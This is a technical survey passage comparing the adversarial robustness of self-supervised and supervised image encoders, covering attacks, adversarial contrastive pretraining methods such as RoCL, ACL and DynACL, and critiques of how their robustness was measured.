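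A real attacker would use whichever attack works, and against such an attacker all eight classifiers have almost no robustness at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The classifiers differ in robustness only under smaller changes or weaker attacks. At radius 0.25, four self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one by four to seven points, and the other three trail it by about nine.

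The average also depends on how many versions of each attack it includes. One family of universal attacks, L4A, disturbs a network's first layers and appears in three versions. DINO resists all three much better than the supervised model. Leaving out all three would widen the supervised model's lead over DINO from 0.3 to 2.7 points.

Most of the self-supervised encoders' advantage comes from universal attacks. MoCoV3 leads the supervised model by less than three points on attacks computed for each image, but by almost ten on universal ones (47.8% to 38.0%). Six of the seven self-supervised encoders score higher than the supervised one on universal attacks, although SimCLR's lead is only 0.3 points. These results give some support to the weaker version of claim A when the attacker has to use the same pattern on every image.

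The results also complicate Gupta and colleagues' argument that contrastive learning makes models more vulnerable. MoCoV3 and SimCLR use the same kind of contrastive loss, but one has the highest average accuracy under attack and the other has the lowest. Class separation is central to Gupta and colleagues' explanation, but Çağatan and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how well each encoder separated the CIFAR-10 classes and how robust it was.

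### What else differed between the encoders

Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not hold everything constant across methods. The methods altered images differently during pretraining, and no public encoders were available that would have removed this difference. The encoders also trained for different lengths of time, typically longer for self-supervised methods than for supervised ones. For Barlow Twins and VICReg, only the encoder was public, so the team trained new ImageNet heads, which lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

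Their additional tests show that a difference in training length can account for most of MoCoV3's lead over the supervised model. MoCoV3's average accuracy under attack was 35.7% after 100 passes through the training images, 38.8% after 300 and 40.5% after 1,000. The supervised model's was 34.5%, so MoCoV3's lead grew from 1.2 points to six with longer training. But the share of clean accuracy lost barely changed, falling from 48% to 46%, and by this measure even the briefly trained MoCoV3 did better than the supervised model.

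The image alterations used in pretraining may matter even more. BYOL's average was 38.9% in its standard form but 28.4% when pretrained without colour distortions. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 74.6% to 63.8%.

The two earlier versions of MoCoV3 averaged 17.4% and 32.4% under attack. Çağatan and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to two small networks that later versions attach to the encoder during pretraining. This is plausible, but the image alterations and the number of images per training step also changed. The comparison uses only one trained encoder of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of a method from chance differences between training runs.

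### New tasks with a frozen encoder

The most favourable evidence for self-supervised pretraining comes from linear probing on nine other image datasets. The seven self-supervised encoders had average accuracies under attack of 32.4% to 40.3%, compared with 31.2% for the supervised encoder. Part of that advantage comes from clean accuracy, which was higher for six of the seven. Under attack, the self-supervised encoder SwAV lost about 60% of its clean accuracy, the same share as the supervised encoder.

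The results on CIFAR-10 were different. One of the attacks was the single-step fast gradient sign method, run at the same two radii as before.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifiers | Supervised | Self-supervised, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 91.0% to 94.7% |
| Single step, radius 0.25 | 42.8% | 19.4% to 37.9% |
| Single step, radius 1 | 29.7% | 47.5% to 59.9% |
| PGD with 40 steps, radius 0.25 | 36.5% | 20.7% to 34.4% |
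| PGD with 40 steps, radius 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the single-step attack at the smaller radius, the supervised model lost 53% of its clean accuracy and the self-supervised models lost 58% to 79%. When the radius was quadrupled, the accuracy of every self-supervised model rose, which shows that the attack's search failed. A single large step can easily overshoot the changes that would have fooled the model. The self-supervised models' large lead at this radius is therefore a measurement error. PGD, which takes smaller steps, reduced all eight models' accuracy to zero at the same radius. A study that used only the single-step attack at radius 1 would have wrongly reported strong evidence for claim A.

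The heads may explain part of the supervised model's advantage on CIFAR-10. Çağatan and colleagues compared how far the single-step attack moved the head's scores z with how far it moved the encoder's representation g:

M = average ‖z(x+δ) − z(x)‖₂ / average ‖g(x+δ) − g(x)‖₂

On CIFAR-10, M was 0.7 for the supervised model and between 1.7 and 4.2 for the self-supervised ones, so the heads on the self-supervised encoders stretched the encoder's movement two to six times as much. This stretching corresponds to ‖W‖ in the bound from Nern and colleagues, and a large value can cancel the benefit of a stable encoder. A large M doesn't prove fragility, though, because when a classifier's scores are larger, it may also take a larger change to flip its answer.

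A second ratio makes the same comparison for changes in direction, so the size of the scores doesn't affect it. Together, the two ratios accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss across the probed classifiers, depending on the dataset. This evidence is only suggestive, because a formula with two inputs can fit eight models well by chance.

### Fine-tuning narrows the gap

Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images reduced the differences between the models. Averaged over the nine datasets and all attacks, MoCoV3's lead over the supervised model fell from nine points to four (51.7% against 47.6%), and SimCLR and SwAV dropped below the supervised model. On attacks computed for each image, only BYOL and MoCoV3 still did better than the supervised model.

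Individual models' results changed a lot. Under the single-step attack at radius 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the supervised model went from the highest accuracy of the eight to the lowest. It kept 62.3%, while SwAV, which had been last, kept 79.9%. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned supervised model came third.

Çağatan and colleagues also checked whether the models that lost the most accuracy on ImageNet lost the most on the new tasks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

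| Kind of attack | ImageNet and linear probing | ImageNet and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for each image | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Universal | 0.83 | 0.88 |

If the encoder stays frozen, its robustness on ImageNet therefore helps predict the classifier's robustness. After fine-tuning, it seems to help only for universal attacks. These correlations come from eight models, so their exact values are uncertain.

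Fine-tuned models also lost less of their clean accuracy to attacks computed for each image, about 49% on average compared with 60% for linear probing. This doesn't mean they were safe, because the average again includes many weak attacks.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) can't test claim A because it has no self-supervised model, or model trained from scratch, to compare with the three supervised networks it fine-tuned.

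### Segmentation and detection

In segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and Çağatan and colleagues scored this by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. With frozen encoders on the Pascal VOC photographs, attacks reduced the supervised model's score from 74.2 to 16.5 out of 100, and the self-supervised models' scores from about 77 to between 18.8 and 20.5. On Cityscapes, which shows street scenes, the supervised model came third of eight. Every model lost roughly three-quarters or more of its score. Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers added on top of the encoder.

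The results for detection, where a model draws boxes around objects, show no clear pattern. With frozen encoders, the supervised model came fifth of eight on a dataset of pictures of people and last on the larger COCO dataset. It also came last on the pictures of people when the team trained the encoders along with the detector. VICReg, one of the better encoders on ImageNet, came second to last on the pictures of people when frozen.

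### Vision transformers

Two of the methods, DINO and MoCoV3, also have public encoders built as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Changing the architecture had opposite effects on their average ImageNet accuracy under attack:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Transformer of similar size | Transformer about four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 34.2% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
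| MoCoV3 | 40.5% | 28.5% | 37.7% |

MoCoV3 leads DINO by six points with ResNet-50 but trails it by 13 with a transformer of similar size. A ranking of pretraining methods based on one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

Some of the difference may come from the attacks. Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt several universal attacks designed for convolutional networks such as ResNet. Three of them left the transformers' accuracy within one point of its clean value, while another cut all four transformers to 0.1% but left both ResNets above 67%. The effect has the same direction for attacks computed separately for each image, at least for the smaller transformers. DINO rose from 27.3% to 37.8%, and MoCoV3 fell from 34.0% to 30.4%.

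The large DINO transformer also kept 8.4% accuracy under PGD at radius 1, more than any ResNet. This comparison had no supervised transformer, so it can't show whether self-supervision or the architecture was responsible.

### Measuring an encoder without labels

The evaluations so far test an encoder through a classifier or some other task built on it. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proposes measuring the encoder itself. Its two main measures compare the encoder's representation of an attacked image with its representations of other images, so they need neither labels nor a task.

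The first measure, breakaway risk, concerns an attacker who tries to push an image's representation as far as possible from where it started. Take two random images x and x′, and let x̂ be the attacked version of x. Breakaway risk is the probability that x̂ ends up closer to x′ than to x:

P[ d(g(x̂), g(x′)) < d(g(x̂), g(x)) ]

Here g is the encoder and d is a distance between representations. Suppose the representation is a single number, with x at 0 and x′ at 10. If the attack can move x to 6, the attacked image is 6 away from its original but only 4 from x′, so it has broken away.

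The second measure, overlap risk, concerns an attacker who tries to make one image look like another to the encoder. The tester attacks both images, x and x′, pushing each towards the other. They overlap if the altered x′ is closer to the original x than the altered x is. In the same example, suppose the attacker can move x up to 4 and x′ down to 3. The altered x′ is now nearer to 0 than the altered x is, so someone looking only at the representations would mistake x′ for x.

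Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared six self-supervised encoders and found that none was the most robust overall. An attacker could push the representations of one encoder, AMDIM, a long way, and its breakaway risk was 10.5 times that of SimCLR. But AMDIM was also the hardest to steer toward a chosen target image, and its overlap risk was 2.7 times lower than that of an earlier version of MoCo. The representations of another encoder, PixPro, moved least under untargeted attacks.

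These are older encoders, but the result shows why a single score can mislead. An encoder that ranks first when the attacker wants any wrong answer may rank much lower when the attacker wants a specific one. The measures also ignore how a classification head uses the representation, so they can't replace a test of the finished classifier.

After a short period of label-free adversarial training, every version of MoCoV2 that Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained was more robust than every ordinary self-supervised encoder on every label-free measure. The training also lowered accuracy by seven to ten points.

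### Attacks on a public encoder

An attacker can also use a public encoder to prepare attacks before knowing what anyone has built on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* tries to solve this problem.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska demonstrated one version, which they call impersonation. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a cat until its representation is close to that of a particular dog. A classifier that receives only the representation will then probably label the picture "dog", even though the attacker has never had access to the classifier. Adversarial training of the encoder halved the success rate of a five-step attack. With 50 steps, the attack succeeded about as often as it did against the ordinary encoder, although the changes to the pictures were easier for a person to notice.

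Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied the risk on a larger scale in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They built 352 classifiers from 21 families of public self-supervised encoders, using four fine-tuning methods and four datasets. They then attacked each classifier in two ways, neither of which used its weights.

In the first, the attacker builds a substitute classifier on the same public encoder, runs an ordinary white-box attack on it and sends the altered images to the target. About 20,000 pairs of substitute and target varied in how closely the substitute matched the target's training data and fine-tuning method, which made it possible to measure how much knowing each one helps the attacker.

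The second is a task-agnostic attack, which uses only the encoder. It runs PGD on the angle-based distance between the representations of the altered image x̃ and the original x:

L(x, x̃) = 1 − cos( g(x̃), g(x) )

The attack can start from a random point near the original. This helps because the distance is at its minimum when the two images are identical, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction to follow.

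Arakelyan and colleagues found that the encoder-only attack beat a strong black-box attack that queries the target, and often came close to a white-box attack. It was generally more effective than building a substitute with limited knowledge of the target. Having the encoder's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developers built the classifier.

Keeping the final classifier secret therefore gives little protection if the encoder is public and an attacker can identify it. The attacker can work offline, whereas a black-box attack needs repeated queries that a company might notice or block. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the risk, since the attacks still worked on classifiers whose developers had fine-tuned the encoder's weights.

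Arakelyan and colleagues didn't include classifiers trained from scratch, so their results don't show that pretraining makes a network's features more fragile. The added danger comes from the attacker's access to the encoder, so a company that pretrained the same encoder and kept it private would largely avoid that danger.

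## Does adversarial training in one stage carry over to other attacks?

Pretraining can make later adversarial training work better, at least against the attack the developer trains on. In the experiments below, the gain in robust accuracy ranges from about half a point to more than 11 points, depending on how much extra data the pretraining adds and how strong the unpretrained baseline is. There is much less evidence about unseen attacks. The best-known result in favour of claim B comes from a method called RoCL, and its scores on ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are probably too high. Nearly all of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and uses small networks and small images.

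### Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on labeled ImageNet pictures, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels and attacked at every training step. They then adversarially trained it on CIFAR-10 for only five passes through the data. The network kept 57.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, while a network adversarially trained from random weights for 100 passes kept 45.8%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy hardly differed.

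Much of this robustness was already in the encoder. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze it and adversarially trained only the last layer, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.6%, slightly higher than that of the network trained from random weights. In a check with smaller networks, removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data lowered robust accuracy by only about one point, so the gain didn't depend on pretraining on more pictures of the same objects.

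The pretrained network, however, had over a million extra labelled images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the attacks in pretraining from that of the extra data. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness, but that may partly reflect the short fine-tuning. If the cleanly pretrained network also got only five passes at a low learning rate, it had little time to become robust.

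### A grid of pretraining and fine-tuning choices

Chen and colleagues removed the data advantage by using the same CIFAR-10 training images in both stages. They pretrained networks on three self-supervised tasks. In Selfie, the network picks the patch that fills a hole in the image. In Rotation, it predicts how far the image has been turned, and in Jigsaw, it predicts how the image's patches have been shuffled. They loaded the pretrained weights into the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 and initialized the rest of the network randomly.

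The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. "Frozen" means the pretrained blocks did not change during training for the task.

| Pretraining | Training for the task | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole network, clean images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Whole network, attacked images | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Clean | Whole network, clean images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
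| Clean | Whole network, attacked images | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Frozen, clean images | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Frozen, attacked images | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | Whole network, clean images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Whole network, attacked images | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network left no robustness, even when the encoder had been adversarially pretrained. A developer who downloads such an encoder and fine-tunes it in the usual way could therefore lose all its protection.

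With adversarial fine-tuning, clean pretraining raised robust accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points over no pretraining. Adversarial pretraining raised it by 2.4 to 3.8 points, and it beat clean pretraining only with Selfie. In this experiment, almost all of the benefit came from pretraining itself, not the attacks used in it. This supports claim C for the attack used in training. The pretrained networks also reached their selected versions sooner, after 45 to 60 passes through the data, compared with 99 for the unpretrained one.

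Differences of less than a point in this grid mean little, because the paper gives the last Jigsaw figure as 49.61% in one table and 48.83% in another. The paper also reports identical results, including the number of passes, for clean Jigsaw pretraining and for pretraining with random noise, so one of the two may be a copying error.

The gain of about three points may be an overestimate. Chen and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep by its clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks can lose robustness on new images when training goes on too long, a problem known as robust overfitting. After 99 passes, the unpretrained network may have been less robust than it was earlier in training.

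Chen and colleagues also tested 12 "unforeseen" attacks that they had not used in training. A network with adversarial Rotation pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning did better than the comparison network on all 12, by 1.03 to 6.53 points. The comparison network came from an earlier method that adversarially trains a network on rotation and classification at the same time, so it was not an unpretrained network.

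Both networks learned the rotation task and had adversarial training. The result suggests that learning to predict rotation first is better than learning it alongside classification, although the pretrained network was 0.74 points worse on the ℓ∞ attack it had trained on. The comparison doesn't show whether either network would beat plain adversarial training on the 12 attacks, which would be necessary to support claim C. It also doesn't show whether the attacks in pretraining helped, because it didn't include a network pretrained without them.

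### How RoCL trains an encoder without labels

Kim and colleagues published the most direct test of claim B in 2020. Their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), adds attacks to the contrastive method SimCLR. For each image x in a batch, it works as follows:

1. Make two randomly altered copies, t(x) and t′(x), by cropping, flipping and recolouring.
2. Attack t(x) with seven steps of PGD on the contrastive loss, within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.
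3. Update the encoder so that t(x), t′(x) and the attacked copy all have similar representations, different from those of other images.

The contrastive loss for a copy a, with a set P of copies it should resemble and a set N of copies it shouldn't, is

L_con(a; P, N) = −log [ Σ_P e^(sim(a,p)/τ) / ( Σ_P e^(sim(a,p)/τ) + Σ_N e^(sim(a,n)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two representations after a small extra network has processed them, and τ is 0.5. The full RoCL loss has two terms:

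L = L_con( t(x); {t′(x), t(x)+δ}, N ) + λ · L_con( t(x)+δ; {t′(x)}, N )

Here, δ is the change the attack makes, and λ is 1/256. Suppose t(x) has a similarity of 0.9 to t′(x), 0.2 to its own attacked copy, and 0.1 and −0.2 to two other images. The first term is then about 0.22. If training raises the similarity between t(x) and its attacked copy from 0.2 to 0.9, the term falls to about 0.15.

After 1,000 passes, Kim and colleagues discarded the extra network, froze the encoder and trained a linear head on clean labelled images. In a second version, they trained the head on images under ℓ∞ attack. Neither version included ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks in training, so those attacks were unseen in both stages.

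The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, in percent. The second and third columns of figures are for supervised and RoCL models, both trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255.

| Test | Ordinary supervised | Supervised adversarial training | RoCL, clean head | RoCL, attacked head | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.82 | 81.63 | 83.71 | 80.43 | 91.25 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.00 | 44.50 | 40.27 | 47.69 | 0.63 |
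| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.00 | 14.47 | 9.55 | 15.53 | 0.08 |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 20.77 | 72.26 | 66.39 | 68.30 | 15.30 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 12.96 | 59.26 | 63.82 | 66.19 | 2.08 |
| ℓ1, 7.84 | 28.47 | 66.74 | 79.21 | 77.31 | 41.49 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 15.56 | 55.74 | 76.17 | 75.05 | 25.76 |

Taken at face value, these results strongly support claim B. RoCL with a clean head is four points worse than supervised adversarial training on the attack that both trained on, but 20 points better on the larger ℓ1 attack. The comparison with SimCLR, which pretrains without attacks, suggests that pretraining on ℓ∞ attacks produced most of RoCL's resistance to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

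### Reasons to doubt RoCL's ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores

Several patterns in the published numbers suggest that the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks were too weak, but nobody is known to have checked this by repeating the tests with a stronger attack.

RoCL's curves are suspiciously flat. Raising the ℓ2 radius from 0 to 0.25 lowers its accuracy by 17 points, but raising the radius from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by only another 2.6, while the supervised model loses 13 points over that second step. The flatness could come from an attack that fails to use the larger radius, though a network could in principle have such a curve.

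The ℓ2 and ℓ1 results are also hard to reconcile. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.25 has an ℓ1 size of at most 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 13.9 could therefore use every change available to the ℓ2 attack. Since the ℓ2 attack cut RoCL's accuracy to 66.39%, its true accuracy at that ℓ1 limit can't be higher. Yet Kim and colleagues measured 76.17% at an ℓ1 limit of 12. If both figures were accurate, RoCL would lose at least 9.78 points between 12 and 13.9, after losing only 7.5 between 0 and 12. It is much more likely that the ℓ1 search missed many successful changes. The supervised model's figures don't have this problem.

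The undefended supervised model kept 12.96% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which allows every ℓ∞ change of up to 2.3/255. Gupta and colleagues' ordinary supervised model, a different network, had only 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at less than half that ℓ∞ radius, so a strong attack should have left the undefended model with very little accuracy. The same ℓ2 attack cut SimCLR's accuracy to 2.08%, so it seems to have been stronger against some networks than others.

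The advantage on ℓ1 attacks also comes and goes with details that shouldn't matter much. This table shows accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 12 for two network sizes:

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 55.74% | 52.45% |
| RoCL, clean head | 76.17% | 80.02% |
| RoCL, then adversarial fine-tuning | 56.07% | 79.22% |
| RoCL, then adversarial fine-tuning with a contrastive loss added | 81.18% | 64.56% |

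Adversarial fine-tuning removes the whole advantage on ResNet-18 and almost none of it on ResNet-50. Adding the contrastive loss then has opposite effects on the two networks. If RoCL had simply learned more general features, the results would probably be more consistent across the two networks.

The ResNet-18 results after fine-tuning are unfavourable to claim C. The network with RoCL pretraining did worse than the one with supervised adversarial training alone in three of the four ℓ2 and ℓ1 tests, and was ahead by 0.3 points in the fourth.

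RoCL kept 77.35% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based method, but only 40.27% under PGD. If both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, the Carlini–Wagner attack was far too weak.

### Re-testing RoCL with AutoAttack

Kim and colleagues checked RoCL's ℓ∞ score in one of the usual ways, by raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. Accuracy fell only from 40.27% to 39.74%, but the stronger attacks in AutoAttack caused many more errors.

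Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, tested RoCL with a clean linear head and attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy was 39.54% under PGD and 28.38% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of their supervised adversarially trained encoder dropped much less, from 44.4% to 42.22%. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, separately measured 26.12% for RoCL and 46.23% for supervised adversarial training.

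So RoCL's deficit on the attack it trained on is 14 to 20 points, not four as in the original comparison. The re-tested RoCL models were four to six points less accurate on clean images than the one Kim and colleagues reported, which might explain a little of the difference. But Fan and colleagues' PGD result is close to the original, so most of the difference comes from the attack used.

Both re-tests showed that PGD overstates RoCL's robustness by much more than it overstates the supervised model's. They used only ℓ∞ attacks, so they don't directly show that the ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores are wrong, but a similar error in those scores could create a false advantage on unseen attacks. Some robustness probably does carry over from ℓ∞ to the other norms, because RoCL did so much better than SimCLR. It remains unknown whether more carries over than with supervised adversarial training.

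### What ACL, AdvCL and DynACL changed

Three later methods kept RoCL's basic idea and produced more robust encoders.

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL). ACL computes the contrastive loss on two clean copies of an image and again on two attacked copies, then adds the two losses. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network using averages from the training data. These averages differ between clean and attacked images, so ACL stores a separate set for each and shares all the other weights. After adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy under PGD was 52.82% with separate sets and 40.10% with a single set.

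Robustness depends on which set is used. With the set for attacked images, a frozen ACL encoder with a clean linear head had 79.76% clean accuracy and 30.31% robust accuracy. With the other set, the same encoder weights had 91.02% clean accuracy and 0.20% robust accuracy. A developer who chose the set with the higher clean accuracy would therefore get almost no protection.

Fan and colleagues' method, AdvCL, attacks the whole original image, as an attacker would at test time, whereas earlier methods attacked cropped and recoloured copies. In one comparison, attacking the whole image raised robust accuracy under PGD from 43.51% to 50.19%. AdvCL also gives the encoder an extra copy containing only the image's fine detail. It then sorts the images into clusters using another pretrained encoder, treats each cluster as a class, and adds adversarial training on those classes. This is meant to make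 the encoder resist attacks that change an image's class, as well as attacks that confuse it with another image.

That other encoder had been trained on ImageNet, so AdvCL benefited from extra data. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one trained on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, about the same as ACL's.

Luo and colleagues' own method, DynACL, deals with a conflict between contrastive learning and adversarial training. Contrastive learning needs strong random alterations to learn useful features, but these also make the training images very different from the test images. They can even make images of different classes identical. For example, after heavy cropping, a picture of a bird and one of a cat may both be plain white squares, which no classifier can tell apart. This doesn't happen in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where any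 two training images of different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, so changing each image by up to 8/255 can't make them identical.

A medium strength of alteration helped only partly, giving 41.79% robust accuracy. DynACL therefore starts with strong alterations and gradually weakens them. The strength s begins at 1 and falls by 0.05 every 50 passes, over 1,000 passes in all. The loss shifts at the same time from clean to attacked images:

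L = (1 − w) · L_clean + (1 + w) · L_attacked, where w = ⅔ · (1 − s)

Both parts start with a weight of 1. The weights are 0.67 and 1.33 after 500 passes, and about 0.37 and 1.63 in the last 50 passes. An extended version, DynACL++, adds a short round of adversarial training on clusters, as AdvCL does, but finds the clusters with its own encoder and so needs no extra data.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18 models under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The 2021 figures are from Fan and colleagues and the 2023 figures from Luo and colleagues. The encoder in the supervised row came from supervised adversarial training and went through the same second stage as the others.

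| Adversarial pretraining | Frozen, clean head (2021) | Frozen, clean head (2023) | Adversarial fine-tuning (2021) | Adversarial fine-tuning (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.22% | 46.23% | 46.19% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 26.12% | 47.88% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 39.13% | 37.62% | 49.27% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL with ImageNet | 42.57% | 42.57% | 49.77% | 49.97% |
| AdvCL without ImageNet | – | 37.46% | – | 48.58% |
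| DynACL | – | 45.04% | – | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | – | 46.46% | – | 50.31% |

With a frozen encoder, DynACL++ caught up with supervised adversarial training, but its 0.2-point lead is too small to mean much, and it was 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. AdvCL led Fan and colleagues' supervised model by six points under PGD but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack.

Full adversarial fine-tuning shrinks most of the differences between pretraining methods. In the 2023 figures, the gap between RoCL and DynACL is 19 points with a frozen encoder and 5.5 points after fine-tuning. The choice of baseline also has a large effect. ACL scores three points above the supervised encoder in the 2021 figures but only half a point above it in the 2023 ones, although ACL's own score barely changes.

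### How much does adversarial fine-tuning gain?

Jiang and colleagues also tested claim C on CIFAR-10 and got a different result from Chen and colleagues. They gave each ResNet-18 network adversarial training with TRADES and measured these accuracies under PGD:

| Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| Clean pretraining (SimCLR) | 81.57% | 49.97% |
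| Chen and colleagues' adversarial Selfie pretraining | 80.05% | 49.83% |
| ACL | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Clean pretraining added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy in this test, compared with more than three in Chen and colleagues' grid. Adversarial Selfie pretraining added 0.5 points here and 3.8 in the grid. The two experiments used different networks, but the baseline probably also explains part of the difference. The unpretrained model in this test was two points more robust than the one in the grid, and Jiang and colleagues chose their fine-tuned models by robust accuracy on held-out images. Some of the gain in the grid may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

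ACL's gain of 3.5 points is more convincing because SimCLR pretraining on the same images gained so little. The difference suggests that including attacks in contrastive pretraining can help, even though attacks in pretraining gave no consistent benefit in Chen and colleagues' tests. But on a Wide ResNet, a much larger network, ACL's gain over random weights was only 1.3 points.

Pretraining also made the later stage faster. The network pretrained with ACL reached 47.38% robust accuracy after one pass of fine-tuning, while the one that started from random weights needed 75 passes to match it.

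The benefit is much larger when few labels are available. With labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, Jiang and colleagues used the pretrained network to guess the other labels and then ran adversarial training on all the images. Robust accuracy under PGD was 50.67%, compared with 30.46% for the best earlier method without pretraining. Of the pretrained network's guesses, 86.73% were correct, compared with 37.67% of the earlier method's, which probably explains most of the gain. Luo and colleagues later measured 45.65% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ACL with the same share of labels, almost as high as supervised adversarial training with every label.

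All of these gains are on the ℓ∞ attack used in training. For unseen attacks, Jiang and colleagues compared ACL only with Selfie pretraining, so their test has the same gap as Chen and colleagues' test. ACL did better on 18 of 19 unseen attacks. Its average lead across all 19 was 2.42 points, smaller than its 2.99-point lead on the ℓ∞ attack. At least one of the 19, Gaussian noise, is random corruption rather than an optimised attack, and others may be too.

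More recent work has moved to larger encoders but has not filled this gap. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) includes no unpretrained model for comparison.

### Fine-tuning can hide or create differences

The settings used in fine-tuning can matter more than the pretraining method. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty called AIR to ACL and DynACL. AIR penalises the model when the distance between the representations of an image and its attacked copy depends on how the image was cropped or recoloured during training.

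In one test, an encoder was pretrained on CIFAR-10, and a linear head was then adversarially trained to classify STL-10 photographs. Adding AIR, the new pretraining method, to DynACL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.13% to 31.24%. The paper then repeated the test with AutoLoRa, which chooses the learning rate and other fine-tuning settings automatically. DynACL now scored 31.34% without AIR and 31.65% with it, so AIR's advantage shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3. Better fine-tuning alone improved DynACL's accuracy about as much as AIR had.

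The effect of the pretraining data also depends on the fine-tuning method. With a frozen DynACL encoder and a classification head trained on clean CIFAR-100 images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.01% when the encoder was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 19.31% when it was pretrained on CIFAR-100. After full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 24.17% and 24.70%, respectively.

The same paper measured accuracy on randomly damaged images, which neither training stage had used. DynACL was nearly eight points more accurate than ACL under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a frozen encoder and a clean head. It was 2.7 points less accurate than ACL on mildly damaged images, about the same as its deficit on clean ones, and the two were almost equal on the most heavily damaged images. DynACL's large gain against the ℓ∞ attack therefore did not bring a similar gain on randomly damaged images.

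## Do pretrained features help to detect new kinds of attack?

Detectors built on large pretrained encoders have caught new kinds of faked voices and images much better than the detectors they replaced. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining, because the pretrained encoders were usually also larger and trained on far more data. For network traffic, one study compared the same model with and without pretraining and found a small gain, though not on new attacks. Some widely cited results for pretrained traffic encoders depended on data leakage.

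### New attacks and optimised attacks

PGD searches for changes that make one particular model fail, but many new attacks don't involve such a search. Someone who fakes a voice with a new speech synthesiser mainly wants to convince human listeners, and may never have tried the result on a detector. The recording then contains whatever traces the synthesiser leaves, and a detector with rich enough features may pick them up.

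A high detection rate on new attacks doesn't show that a detector can resist an attacker who adapts to it. If a detector catches 99% of the fakes from a new synthesiser, an attacker with a copy of the detector can make 500 different recordings, expect about five to get through, and use one of those. Catching altered versions of known attacks doesn't show that a detector will catch new kinds either. Zaro's traffic detectors caught nearly all the altered versions but missed most attacks in some new families.

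### Faked voices

In the ASVspoof public challenges, teams build detectors of faked speech and test them on synthesis methods absent from the training data. The best-known early result for pretraining comes from Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*. They took a detector called AASIST and replaced its first layer, a set of 70 audio filters, with XLS-R, a version of the self-supervised speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million weights. XLS-R had learned from genuine speech in 128 languages by identifying hidden stretches of audio from among several candidates.

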